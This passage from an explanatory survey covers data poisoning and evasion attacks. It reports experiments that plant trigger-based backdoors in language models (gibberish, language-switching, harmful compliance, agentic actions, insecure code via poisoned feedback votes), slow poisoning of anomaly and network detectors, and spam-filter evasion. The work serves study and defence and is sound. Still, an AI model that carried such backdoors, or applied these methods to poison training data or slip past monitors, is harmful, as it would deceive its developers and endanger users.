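In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of samples. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*.

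The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

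A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. Then came the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To detect gibberish the researchers used *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is. If a language model gives the $i$-th of $m$ tokens the probability $p_i$, then

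$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\Big)$$

A text whose tokens each have probability 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. The researchers let every model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

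The table shows how the attacker's share changes when the number of documents stays at 250, and how many documents he would need to keep the share he had in the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
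| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The failed attacks also show that the poisoned share of the training data cannot by itself explain whether an attack works. For the smallest model, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0014% of the data and had no effect, while for the largest, a share about nine times smaller was enough for the attack to succeed.

A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The researchers resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them into one training step made each less effective, perhaps because a model needs several successive updates to learn the behaviour.

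Fine-tuning gave similar results with a more dangerous backdoor. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally refuses harmful requests, but it learned to comply when the trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The team also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. In data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, between 50 and 90 poisoned ones produced a success rate above 80%. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

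The title says "near-constant" because the amount of clean data did matter slightly in fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the researchers fitted the success rate with

$$\text{success} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the data set and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an attacker who wants the same success rate in a data set 100 times larger than 1,000 examples needs only about five more poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit as well, so this one should not be trusted far outside the range they tested.

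### Why dilution protects a mean but not a backdoor

Adding clean data dilutes an attacker's effect on a mean. If an attacker adds $k$ points at distance $D$ from the mean of $n$ clean points, the mean moves by $kD/(n+k)$. With 250 points at distance 1,000, the shift is about 0.25 among a million clean points and about 0.0125 among 20 million.

Now imagine a learner that keeps one record of what follows the trigger and another for everything else. Only documents that contain the trigger affect the first record. If $k$ poisoned and $m$ clean documents contain it, the attacker's share of that record is

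$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

The total amount of data does not appear in this expression. If nobody else uses the trigger, $m$ is zero and the attacker supplies all the relevant evidence, whether the data set has a million documents or a billion. If the trigger were a phrase that occurs in one clean document per million, a billion clean documents would contain it 1,000 times, outnumbering the attacker's 250. So dilution should protect against common triggers, but Souly and colleagues didn't test that prediction.

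The bounds in the previous section still hold, because they concern average error and ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

A neural network uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so training on clean documents can change how it responds to a trigger those documents don't contain. How far a network behaves as if it kept separate records therefore has to be tested, and the 2025 experiments give only a partial answer.

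Even if larger models learn more from each example, which might happen to offset dilution, this can't fully explain why they still learned the backdoor. The 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models learned it about equally well from half and from double the usual amount of clean text, and in the fine-tuning experiments the model stayed the same while the clean data grew a hundredfold. The models also behaved normally without the trigger and mostly ignored similar-looking strings, as one would expect if they had learned a narrow exception.

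However, when the researchers stopped the poisoning and continued pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened, even though that text had nothing to do with the trigger. In the main experiment, the poisoned documents were spread throughout training, so the model kept training on new ones, which may have offset this weakening. An attacker whose documents all came early might do worse. In the fine-tuning experiments, poisoned data concentrated at the beginning was mostly ineffective.

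### When clean data helps the attacker

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. The simplest case used a small network that already recognized handwritten digits. The researchers fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

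Before the clean images arrived, two features could explain the false label: the patch, and the fact that the digit was between 0 and 4. The clean images ruled out the second, so the network attached the label to the patch and applied it to other digits. (Patched images of 0 to 4 came out as 7 almost every time in either case. The clean data widened the backdoor's reach.)

In an experiment with a language model, poisoned data had an effect only when the researchers mixed it with clean data. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and another copy fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After fine-tuning on this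 mixture, 72% of the model's answers to prompts mentioning Michael were in German, and none of its answers to other prompts were. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and neither did training on mixtures without the names.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that has one feature for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one for the trigger. It predicts that prompts with the trigger will bring out a fraction $L$ of the behaviour:

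$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger. The paper uses $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ as illustrative values. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same task, but stays at 3% if the clean examples are unrelated.

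The 76% figure is close to the observed 72%, but this is weak evidence because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. The prediction about resemblance is a better test. When they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. But the regression cannot explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a hypothesis.

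The experiments mostly fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which clean data had no effect or weakened the poison. Still, a developer who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could miss the poison.

### Later training and more harmful behaviour

A model that writes gibberish after a secret word does little damage, and Anthropic described its result as applying to simple, low-stakes backdoors. A serious attacker would want the model to do something harmful, and that behaviour would have to survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a product.

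Souly and colleagues imitated that training by teaching the models they had backdoored to switch into German to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know the behaviour cannot write them. Defenders are better placed against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, because developers already train models to refuse such requests.

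*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or 90, created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A further round of training on clean pairs of better and worse answers deactivated it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got the opposite result with a backdoor planted earlier in training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, at most 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. The harmful behaviour survived every stage of this later training and was stronger in the larger models. Tests of the agents' ordinary abilities did not reveal it.

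When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the backdoor was much weaker but still present, though they had only one training run at that level. That was ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study, and it produced only a weak version of a harder behaviour, so 250 should not be taken as the number needed for backdoors in general. Because all their models were trained on the same amount of text, the experiment cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour.

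*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a different effect of model size. The poison entered through public web discussions and favoured one of two competing names. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the effect was roughly the same at every size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The two studies' size ranges overlap only partly, and this one measured a general preference, whereas Hu and colleagues measured an action tied to a trigger. Clean fine-tuning may correct everyday answers more readily than a response that the fine-tuning data never triggers, but neither experiment tested this.

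The attacker's share did affect the preference. In the smallest model before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens made the model choose the favoured name 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, while poisoning 0.001% raised it by only 3.0 points. The model size was constant, so the number of poisoned tokens fell too. Even a 0.001% share can do harm without a trigger. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to spread harmful errors, while their scores on standard medical tests stayed the same.

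*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned pretraining data depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. This appears to challenge the constant number reported in the 2025 study, but only indirectly, because the theory's experiments measured how much the poison raises perplexity on clean text, while the 2025 study measured the model's output after a trigger.

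The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe in the much larger models that companies deploy, but they are extrapolating from models of 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to sabotage AI models through their training data. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), the campaign asks website owners to link to pages prepared with false or harmful information, so that crawlers will collect those pages. Futurism, citing the technology news site The Register, wrote that the group's members work for major US AI companies, but this claim comes from one anonymous source. None of these accounts identifies a model that the campaign has damaged.

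The 2025 study inspired the Poison Fountain campaign, according to The Register, as quoted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The Register summarized the study as showing that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. But the poisoned models in that study worked normally unless the trigger appeared. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, so its text must compete with all the clean text on the same subjects, and the 2025 study gives no reason to think that a few hundred documents could do that.

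False pages can also reach chatbots without going through training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than a day later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, training is unlikely to explain such a fast result. The chatbots probably found the page through a live web search, in which case the amount of clean data in their training sets made no difference.

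## Can a learner that keeps retraining be led astray in small steps?

A company may pretrain a language model only once, but a spam filter or an intrusion detector often retrains every week, or even after every message. It has to follow drift, because a detector that stops learning eventually raises alarms about normal behaviour. But each update takes in data that nobody has checked, so anyone who can send the system a message can help to train it. (Retraining can also go wrong when nobody attacks, because people adjust to the model.)

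Malicious training data can do sudden damage. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, added emails full of dictionary words to the 10,000 training messages of SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. With 101 of these emails, about 1% of the total, the filter blocked so much legitimate mail that it was unusable. The owner of the inbox would soon notice and could restore an older version. An attacker who wants a detector to miss one particular thing but otherwise appear to work normally therefore has a reason to go slowly.

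### Dragging a mean

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast such an attacker can move one of the simplest detectors, using a four-step method that ends with a bound on his gain. The detector starts with $n$ harmless examples, each represented as a point in space, and computes their mean $c$. It flags a new point $x$ if

$$\lVert x-c\rVert>r$$

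where the operator sets the radius $r$ in advance. Points within the radius go into the mean, and the detector discards the rest. This removes the plain mean's weakness to a single distant point.

Suppose the attacker has a malicious request $A$ that lies outside the radius $r$. He cannot alter the stored data, but he can send new points. His best choice is a harmless point at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing $A$. No accepted point can be more than $r$ from the mean, so none could move it further in one step. Once the detector accepts his point, the mean and the edge both move slightly towards $A$, and his next point can lie slightly further out. He repeats this until $A$ is inside the accepted region.

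Let $D$ be the total shift, measured in radii. If the detector keeps all its data, the attacker's $k$-th point is one of $n+k$ and moves the mean by $r/(n+k)$. After $i$ points,

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k}\approx\ln\Big(1+\frac{i}{n}\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad i\approx n\,(e^{D}-1)$$

Each planted point moves the detector less than the one before, so the number of points an attacker must plant grows exponentially with how far they want to move it, as Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph found in 2006. But legitimate points also count for less and less, and eventually the detector can hardly follow real change, which was the reason for retraining it.

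The usual remedy is a fixed window, which holds the number of stored points at $n$. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the detector takes out one copy of the current mean whenever it adds a new point:

$$c_{\text{new}}=c+\frac{1}{n}(x-c)$$

A point at the edge has $\lVert x-c\rVert=r$, so it moves the mean by $r/n$ no matter how many points came before it. After $i$ such points the mean has shifted by $D=i/n$ radii, so the attacker needs only $i=nD$ points to shift it by $D$ radii. For $n=1{,}000$, the two detectors compare as follows.

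| Shift in radii | Points needed if all data is kept | Points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

The practical difference is smaller than the last row suggests. If honest points lie within one radius of the original mean, the detector rejects all of them once the mean has shifted by more than two radii. An operator would probably investigate long before the shift reached five radii.

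Other rules for choosing which point to remove do not help much. Removing a random point gives the same result on average. Removing the oldest point, as an ordinary sliding window does, makes the attack faster. At first the attacker's points replace honest ones from around the original mean, so each replacement moves the mean by more than $r/n$. Later they replace his own points from $n$ steps earlier, and the mean's speed settles at about $2r/n$ per step. A shift of five radii then takes about 2,700 points instead of 5,000.

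A detector can instead remove the stored point nearest to the new one, which moves the mean by only $1/n$ of the distance between the two. When Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 stored points and between 2 and 100 features, the mean still moved at a steady rate. With few features the attacker was about as slow as against a detector that keeps everything, but with many he was faster than against the running-average rule. Their 2010 preprint gives a rough explanation. If $n$ points fill a sphere of radius $r$ evenly in $d$ dimensions, each has a region of radius about $r\,n^{-1/d}$ to itself. For 100 points this radius is $0.1r$ in two dimensions and $0.95r$ in 100 dimensions, so in many dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away.

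### When honest traffic pulls the other way

These calculations assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. A detector in use also receives honest traffic, which pulls the mean back. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability $v$, and otherwise from honest users whose points average to the original mean. Suppose also, for now, that the detector accepts every honest point.

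When the mean has already moved by $D$ radii, the attacker's next point pushes it $1/n$ of a radius further. An honest point lies, on average, $D$ radii behind the current mean and pulls it back by $D/n$. The expected change is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\big[v-(1-v)D\big]$$

At the start $D$ is zero and the push wins. As $D$ grows the pull strengthens, and the two are equal when

$$D=\frac{v}{1-v}$$

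The expected shift approaches this value and never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov's theorem agrees, and also gives the path. After $i$ points,

$$E(D_i)=\frac{v}{1-v}\left[1-\Big(1-\frac{1-v}{n}\Big)^{i}\right]$$

The bracketed term starts at 0 and rises towards 1, so an attacker can expect to move the mean, measured in radii, by at most the ratio of the attacker's points to honest ones. That limit is 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the traffic and 0.25 for one with 20%. The same ratio appeared in Kearns and Li's bound for classifiers.

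When the attacker controls only a share of the traffic, the window size $n$ does not affect the limit of the shift. A larger window only delays him. With 5% of the traffic, the shift reaches half its final value after about 730 points if $n=1{,}000$, and after about 7,300 if $n=10{,}000$. Keeping all the data makes him wait longer but leads to the same limit, because the growing memory weakens the attacker's push and the normal traffic's pull equally.

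However, the formula describes an average. If the window is small, few honest points may arrive for a while by chance, and the mean may briefly go past the limit. The variance shrinks as the window grows. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 points and a 5% share, the shift followed the formula closely over 500,000 steps.

### Limiting false alarms

The assumption that the detector accepts every honest point becomes less realistic as the accepted region moves. Honest points on the side it is moving away from begin to fall outside it. The detector discards them, so they no longer pull the mean back. The attack then speeds up, and the detector rejects more honest points.

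Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector starts rejecting more than a share $\alpha$ of honest traffic, it returns to its original mean. The 2010 preprint also has it stop updating for a while. With this rule the expected shift stays below

$$\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

The same balancing argument explains the formula. Up to a share $\alpha$ of the honest points no longer pull, which can reduce the pull to $(1-v)(1-\alpha)D$. The missing points lie mostly on the side away from $A$, so the average of the remaining points shifts towards $A$, which can add up to $\alpha(1-v)$ to the attacker's push of $v$. If the attacker controls 5% of the traffic and the false-alarm limit is 0.5%, the bound rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. The proof requires honest traffic to be symmetric around the original mean along the line of attack. Real traffic may not be, although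 the bounds held up well in the paper's experiments.

The operator must also measure the false-alarm rate reliably before the mean moves. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, perhaps for 24 hours, and training on it only after estimating the rate. The delay slows the detector's response to real change, so some of the original dilemma remains.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov wanted to find out how far a real attacker would have to move the mean, so they recorded ten days of web requests at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany. They used a random sample of 2,950 from the 145,069 requests recorded. For malicious requests, they used 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

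In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new traffic. The window held 250 requests, and the detector removed the nearest neighbour of each new request. The radius produced false alarms on 0.1% of the training data. The attacker needed to replace between 2% and 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 88 requests, depending on the exploit.

Constructing those requests took some work because most points in the mathematical space do not correspond to any valid string of bytes. Kloft and Laskov approximated the ideal points by joining pieces of real requests, which made the planted requests long and potentially conspicuous. An attacker could hide the text in a part of the request that the server ignores. With these approximations, the mean moved at about half the speed given by the simple $r/n$ calculation.

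The next test limited the attacker's share of traffic. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the edge of the accepted region. Solving $D=v/(1-v)$ for the share gives $v=D/(1+D)$, so the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic. In simulations, the attack for the most distant exploit succeeded with a 16% share and failed with 14%, while the attack for the nearest succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. A false-alarm limit of 0.5% seemed workable because it would rarely interrupt normal updating.

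Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying such shares of the traffic could take prohibitive resources on a highly visible site. But the site they recorded received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker could reach a 15.2% share by planting some 2,600 requests a day, fewer than two a minute. A small site is much less protected because the same share takes fewer requests. Keeping all past data would not make up for this, because the exploits were so close that the mean had to move only a short way. An attacker in full control needs 196 points to move the mean by 0.179 radii with $n=1{,}000$ if the detector keeps everything, and 179 if it uses a window.

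The distances also depend on how the detector represents a request. If a better set of features put the exploits one radius outside the boundary, the required share would be 50%. Results for the centroid do not transfer directly to other detectors. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of planted points separately for three common alternatives: DBSCAN, LOF and the one-class support vector machine.

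### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied a more complicated detector, which watches a whole network for floods of traffic. It relies on *principal component analysis* (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on the links of a network tends to rise and fall together, so a few such directions explain most of the normal variation. If the columns of a matrix $P$ hold these directions, and $y$ lists the current traffic on every link relative to its average, the detector raises an alarm when

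$$\lVert y-PP^{\top}y\rVert^2$$

exceeds a threshold. This is the squared size of whatever the normal patterns fail to explain. A denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a target with traffic, usually leaves a large remainder because it adds traffic along one route only.

The attacker prepares by sending extra traffic, called *chaff*, along that route while the detector is training. The chaff increases the variation on the route until the detector learns that variation as a normal pattern. When the flood comes, the detector subtracts most of it as normal.

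The researchers used traffic measurements taken every five minutes on 54 links of Abilene, a research network that connected 12 sites in the United States. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. When chaff added an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the route, the miss rate doubled, and with 10% it reached 24%. In these tests, the attacker watched the link where his traffic entered the network and sent more chaff when that link was busier. Chaff sent without regard to the existing traffic was less effective, probably because it fitted the normal patterns less well.

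In these tests the attacker did all the poisoning in one week. The group also tried spreading it over many weeks, which they called *Boiling Frog*. The detector retrains each week on recent traffic, and the attacker increases the chaff each week by a constant factor. At 15% growth a week the chaff doubles in five weeks, while at 1% it takes 70. Nelson reports that growth of 5% or 15% made the detector miss significantly more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice. Each week's detector measures the new chaff against a baseline that earlier chaff helped to set, as in the attack on the centroid, though there is no comparable formula here for the largest possible shift.

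Ordinary PCA chooses directions by variance, which a few bursts of chaff can inflate. Their replacement detector, Antidote, uses PCA-Grid, which chooses directions by a measure of spread less sensitive to extreme values. It also needs a new threshold, because with these directions the usual one would flag too much normal traffic as anomalous. Nelson compared the two detectors on all 144 routes between sites. They performed similarly on clean data, but 10% chaff made ordinary PCA significantly worse and affected Antidote only slightly.

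Antidote also removed a weakness unrelated to poisoning. Across 24 weekly models, ordinary PCA consistently left small remainders on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, so an attacker could have hidden a flood there without poisoning the training data first. Antidote left large remainders on both routes. A route at Washington was moderately exposed under both methods.

Robust training reduces the effect of whatever gets into the data. Another approach is to watch for real change in the data, and developers of malware classifiers have built separate programs to detect this drift, which also learn from data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines attacks on drift detectors because they work differently from malware classifiers, and an attack on one may not work on the other.

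### Poisoning a chatbot with votes

Companies that run chatbots often let users mark an answer as good or bad, and periodically train their models on these votes. A user has less power here than someone who plants documents on the web, because the model writes the answers and the user can only vote on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two prepared answers depending on the result. He votes for the answer if it is the one he wants, and against it if it is the other.

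Random choice makes the votes more effective. Suppose the model gives the wanted answer with probability $p$, and each positive vote increases that answer's log-probability by a small gradient step. If the model gives the answer too rarely, the attacker has little to reward. If it always gives the answer, rewarding it again changes nothing. In a simple model with two possible answers, the expected effect of a prompt is proportional to

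$$p(1-p)$$

which is largest at $p=1/2$. The prompt came fairly close to this. Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the wanted answer 47% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time. Zephyr-7B-beta, the model in the main experiments, did so 68% of the time.

The researchers then trained Zephyr on 2,000 feedback records, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection. One goal was to make the model treat a fictional African animal called a wag as real. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. Adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt raised the later figure to 65%, presumably because the training prompt then resembled the test question more. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

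With invented financial news, the rate of false choices rose from 34% to about 81%. It was still 73% when the attacker had 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned records, as Souly and colleagues found for planted documents. They suggest that ordinary feedback teaches the model about other things and so does little to cancel the attacker's votes, much as clean documents without the trigger do little against a backdoor. In the centroid detector, by contrast, every honest point pulls the mean back.

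The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 records, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. When 5,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned, it still gave false answers only 16% of the time. An attack on computer code was more effective. With 200 poisoned records, 60% of the model's programs switched off a check that protects internet connections from interception. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

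The training method mattered too. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate positive and negative votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the paper reports rates of only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers. These effects look considerably smaller than KTO's, though the paper calls them comparable.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between preferring an answer and writing it. The attack was meant to make models criticize AI whenever the subject came up. It used DPO on data that a developer had adopted from elsewhere, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*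 (2025) begins a mathematical analysis of attackers who create preference data to steer a model towards a chosen behaviour.

Each attack in Hillel and colleagues' experiments used a single round of training, but a company may retrain on new votes many times. An attacker could vote again after each update, on a model he has already influenced. His effect might build up over the rounds, or training on other subjects might weaken it, as further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Companies may also filter votes or limit how many they accept from one account, and the experiments on open models could not test these safeguards.

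## Why does a good test score say little about inputs chosen afterwards?

The attacks described so far all change what a model learns. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and searches for inputs that the trained model gets wrong. Even very accurate models make mistakes, and a test score only measures how often those mistakes occur when nobody is searching for them.

A test score predicts later performance if later inputs come from the same distribution as the test data and are independent of one another. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that an attacker can break the first condition by sending unusual inputs and the second by sending the same input repeatedly.

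### One mistake sent many times

Suppose a filter lets through 0.1% of spam. Out of a million independent spam messages, about 1,000 will reach an inbox. Now suppose a spammer picks one message at random and sends a million copies of it. Each copy still has a 0.1% chance of getting through, so the expected number is still 1,000. But the filter treats identical copies alike, so there is a 99.9% chance that none of them gets through and a 0.1% chance that they all do.

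A spammer has no reason to leave this to chance. He can try different messages until one gets through, and then send only that one. With random tries he needs 1,000 on average, and 3,000 give him a 95% chance of success. From then on the filter misses everything he sends, although nothing about it has changed and it would still catch 99.9% of spam in a test. A filter that missed only 0.01% would make him search ten times longer, but once he had found a mistake it would do him just as much good. (Real attackers have much better ways to search than random tries.)

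### Adding innocent words

Unusual inputs can be just as easy to make. Imagine a filter that adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total is above 3:

| Word | Weight | Word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 2.5 | meeting | −1.4 |
| watch | 2.0 | report | −1.1 |
| buy | 1.5 | Tuesday | −0.9 |
| | | thanks | −0.6 |
| | | lunch | −0.5 |

The message "Buy cheap watch" scores 6.0, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", "report" and "Tuesday" at the bottom, the score falls to 2.6 and it gets through. The reader sees the same advertisement with three odd words under it.

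The weights were correct. In a common type of filter called *naive Bayes*, a word's weight is roughly the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. A weight of −1.4 means that "meeting" is about four times as common in legitimate mail. That was true of the training and test mail because spammers had no reason to write about meetings until doing so helped their messages get past the filter.

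### A filter that expects disguises

Dalvi and colleagues worked out how a spammer should respond to a naive Bayes filter, and how the filter should adjust in return. In their model, the spammer earns a fixed amount for each message that gets through and pays for each change he makes to it. The filter's owner gains from correct labels and loses from wrong ones, with a much larger loss for blocking legitimate mail. The owner may also have to pay to measure a feature, which costs almost nothing for email but can be expensive in counter-terrorism.

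If a message $x$ is above the threshold by $g(x)$, the spammer looks for the cheapest set $S$ of changes that closes the gap:

$$\min_{S}\sum_{i\in S}c_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i\in S}r_i\ge g(x)$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of a change and $r_i$ is how much it lowers the score. He makes the cheapest set of changes if it costs less than the message would earn, and otherwise leaves the message alone. Finding the cheapest set exactly is hard in general, but rounding the scores gives a good approximation quickly. If he can only add words and every word costs the same, he starts with the words that lower the score most.

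The filter's owner can run this calculation backwards. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer would send in place of $x$. The probability that a piece of spam arrives in the form $x'$ is then

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

The watch advertisement with three office words now counts as likely spam, because it is what a spammer would have made from the original pitch. The adjustment can also keep legitimate mail from being marked as spam, since a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate if any spammer would have disguised it.

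Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the original spam messages, but all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. The adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the adjustment cut misses from 408 to 164.

These results depend on the spammer behaving as predicted. Suppose he adds all five innocent words from the table, lowering the score to 1.5. The score would stay below 3 if he removed any one of them, even "meeting", so a spammer who made only the changes he needed would have added fewer. The message is therefore not the predicted disguise of any spam, and the sum in the formula includes no disguised spam. The adjusted filter then lets the message through, just as the ordinary one would. This follows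 from a lemma in the paper, but the experiments used only spammers who behaved as predicted.

The filter's owner also has to know the spammer's costs, and the spammer has to know the filter. Dalvi and colleagues accept that neither side is likely to have this knowledge in practice and hope that rough guesses will be enough. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume a perfectly informed attacker.

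When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Spammers added certain innocent words to their messages, and the retrained filter stopped counting those words as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammers dropped them. The words then appeared only in legitimate mail, and the next filter counted them as signs of it again.

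Goodfellow thinks the order of moves matters most. If the attacker commits first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, but the problem is extremely difficult when the defender has to commit first. The adjusted filter is in the easier case as long as its prediction is right, but it is back in the harder case once a spammer learns about the adjustment.

### Why do accurate models have such errors?

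A program that only counts words is easy to fool, as one would expect. More surprisingly, changes too small to see could also fool neural networks, which by about 2013 matched people on some image recognition tests. Goodfellow, who coined the term *adversarial example*, now uses it for any input that someone designs to cause a mistake, however large the change. One of his own examples is a photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading model tagged only as "material".

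Most experiments limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The altered picture then keeps its correct label, so nobody has to check it by eye. Goodfellow describes this setup as a game for basic research and not a realistic security problem, since a real attacker can send any picture. But it gives a clean measure, *robust accuracy*, which is the share of test pictures that a model still gets right under attack.

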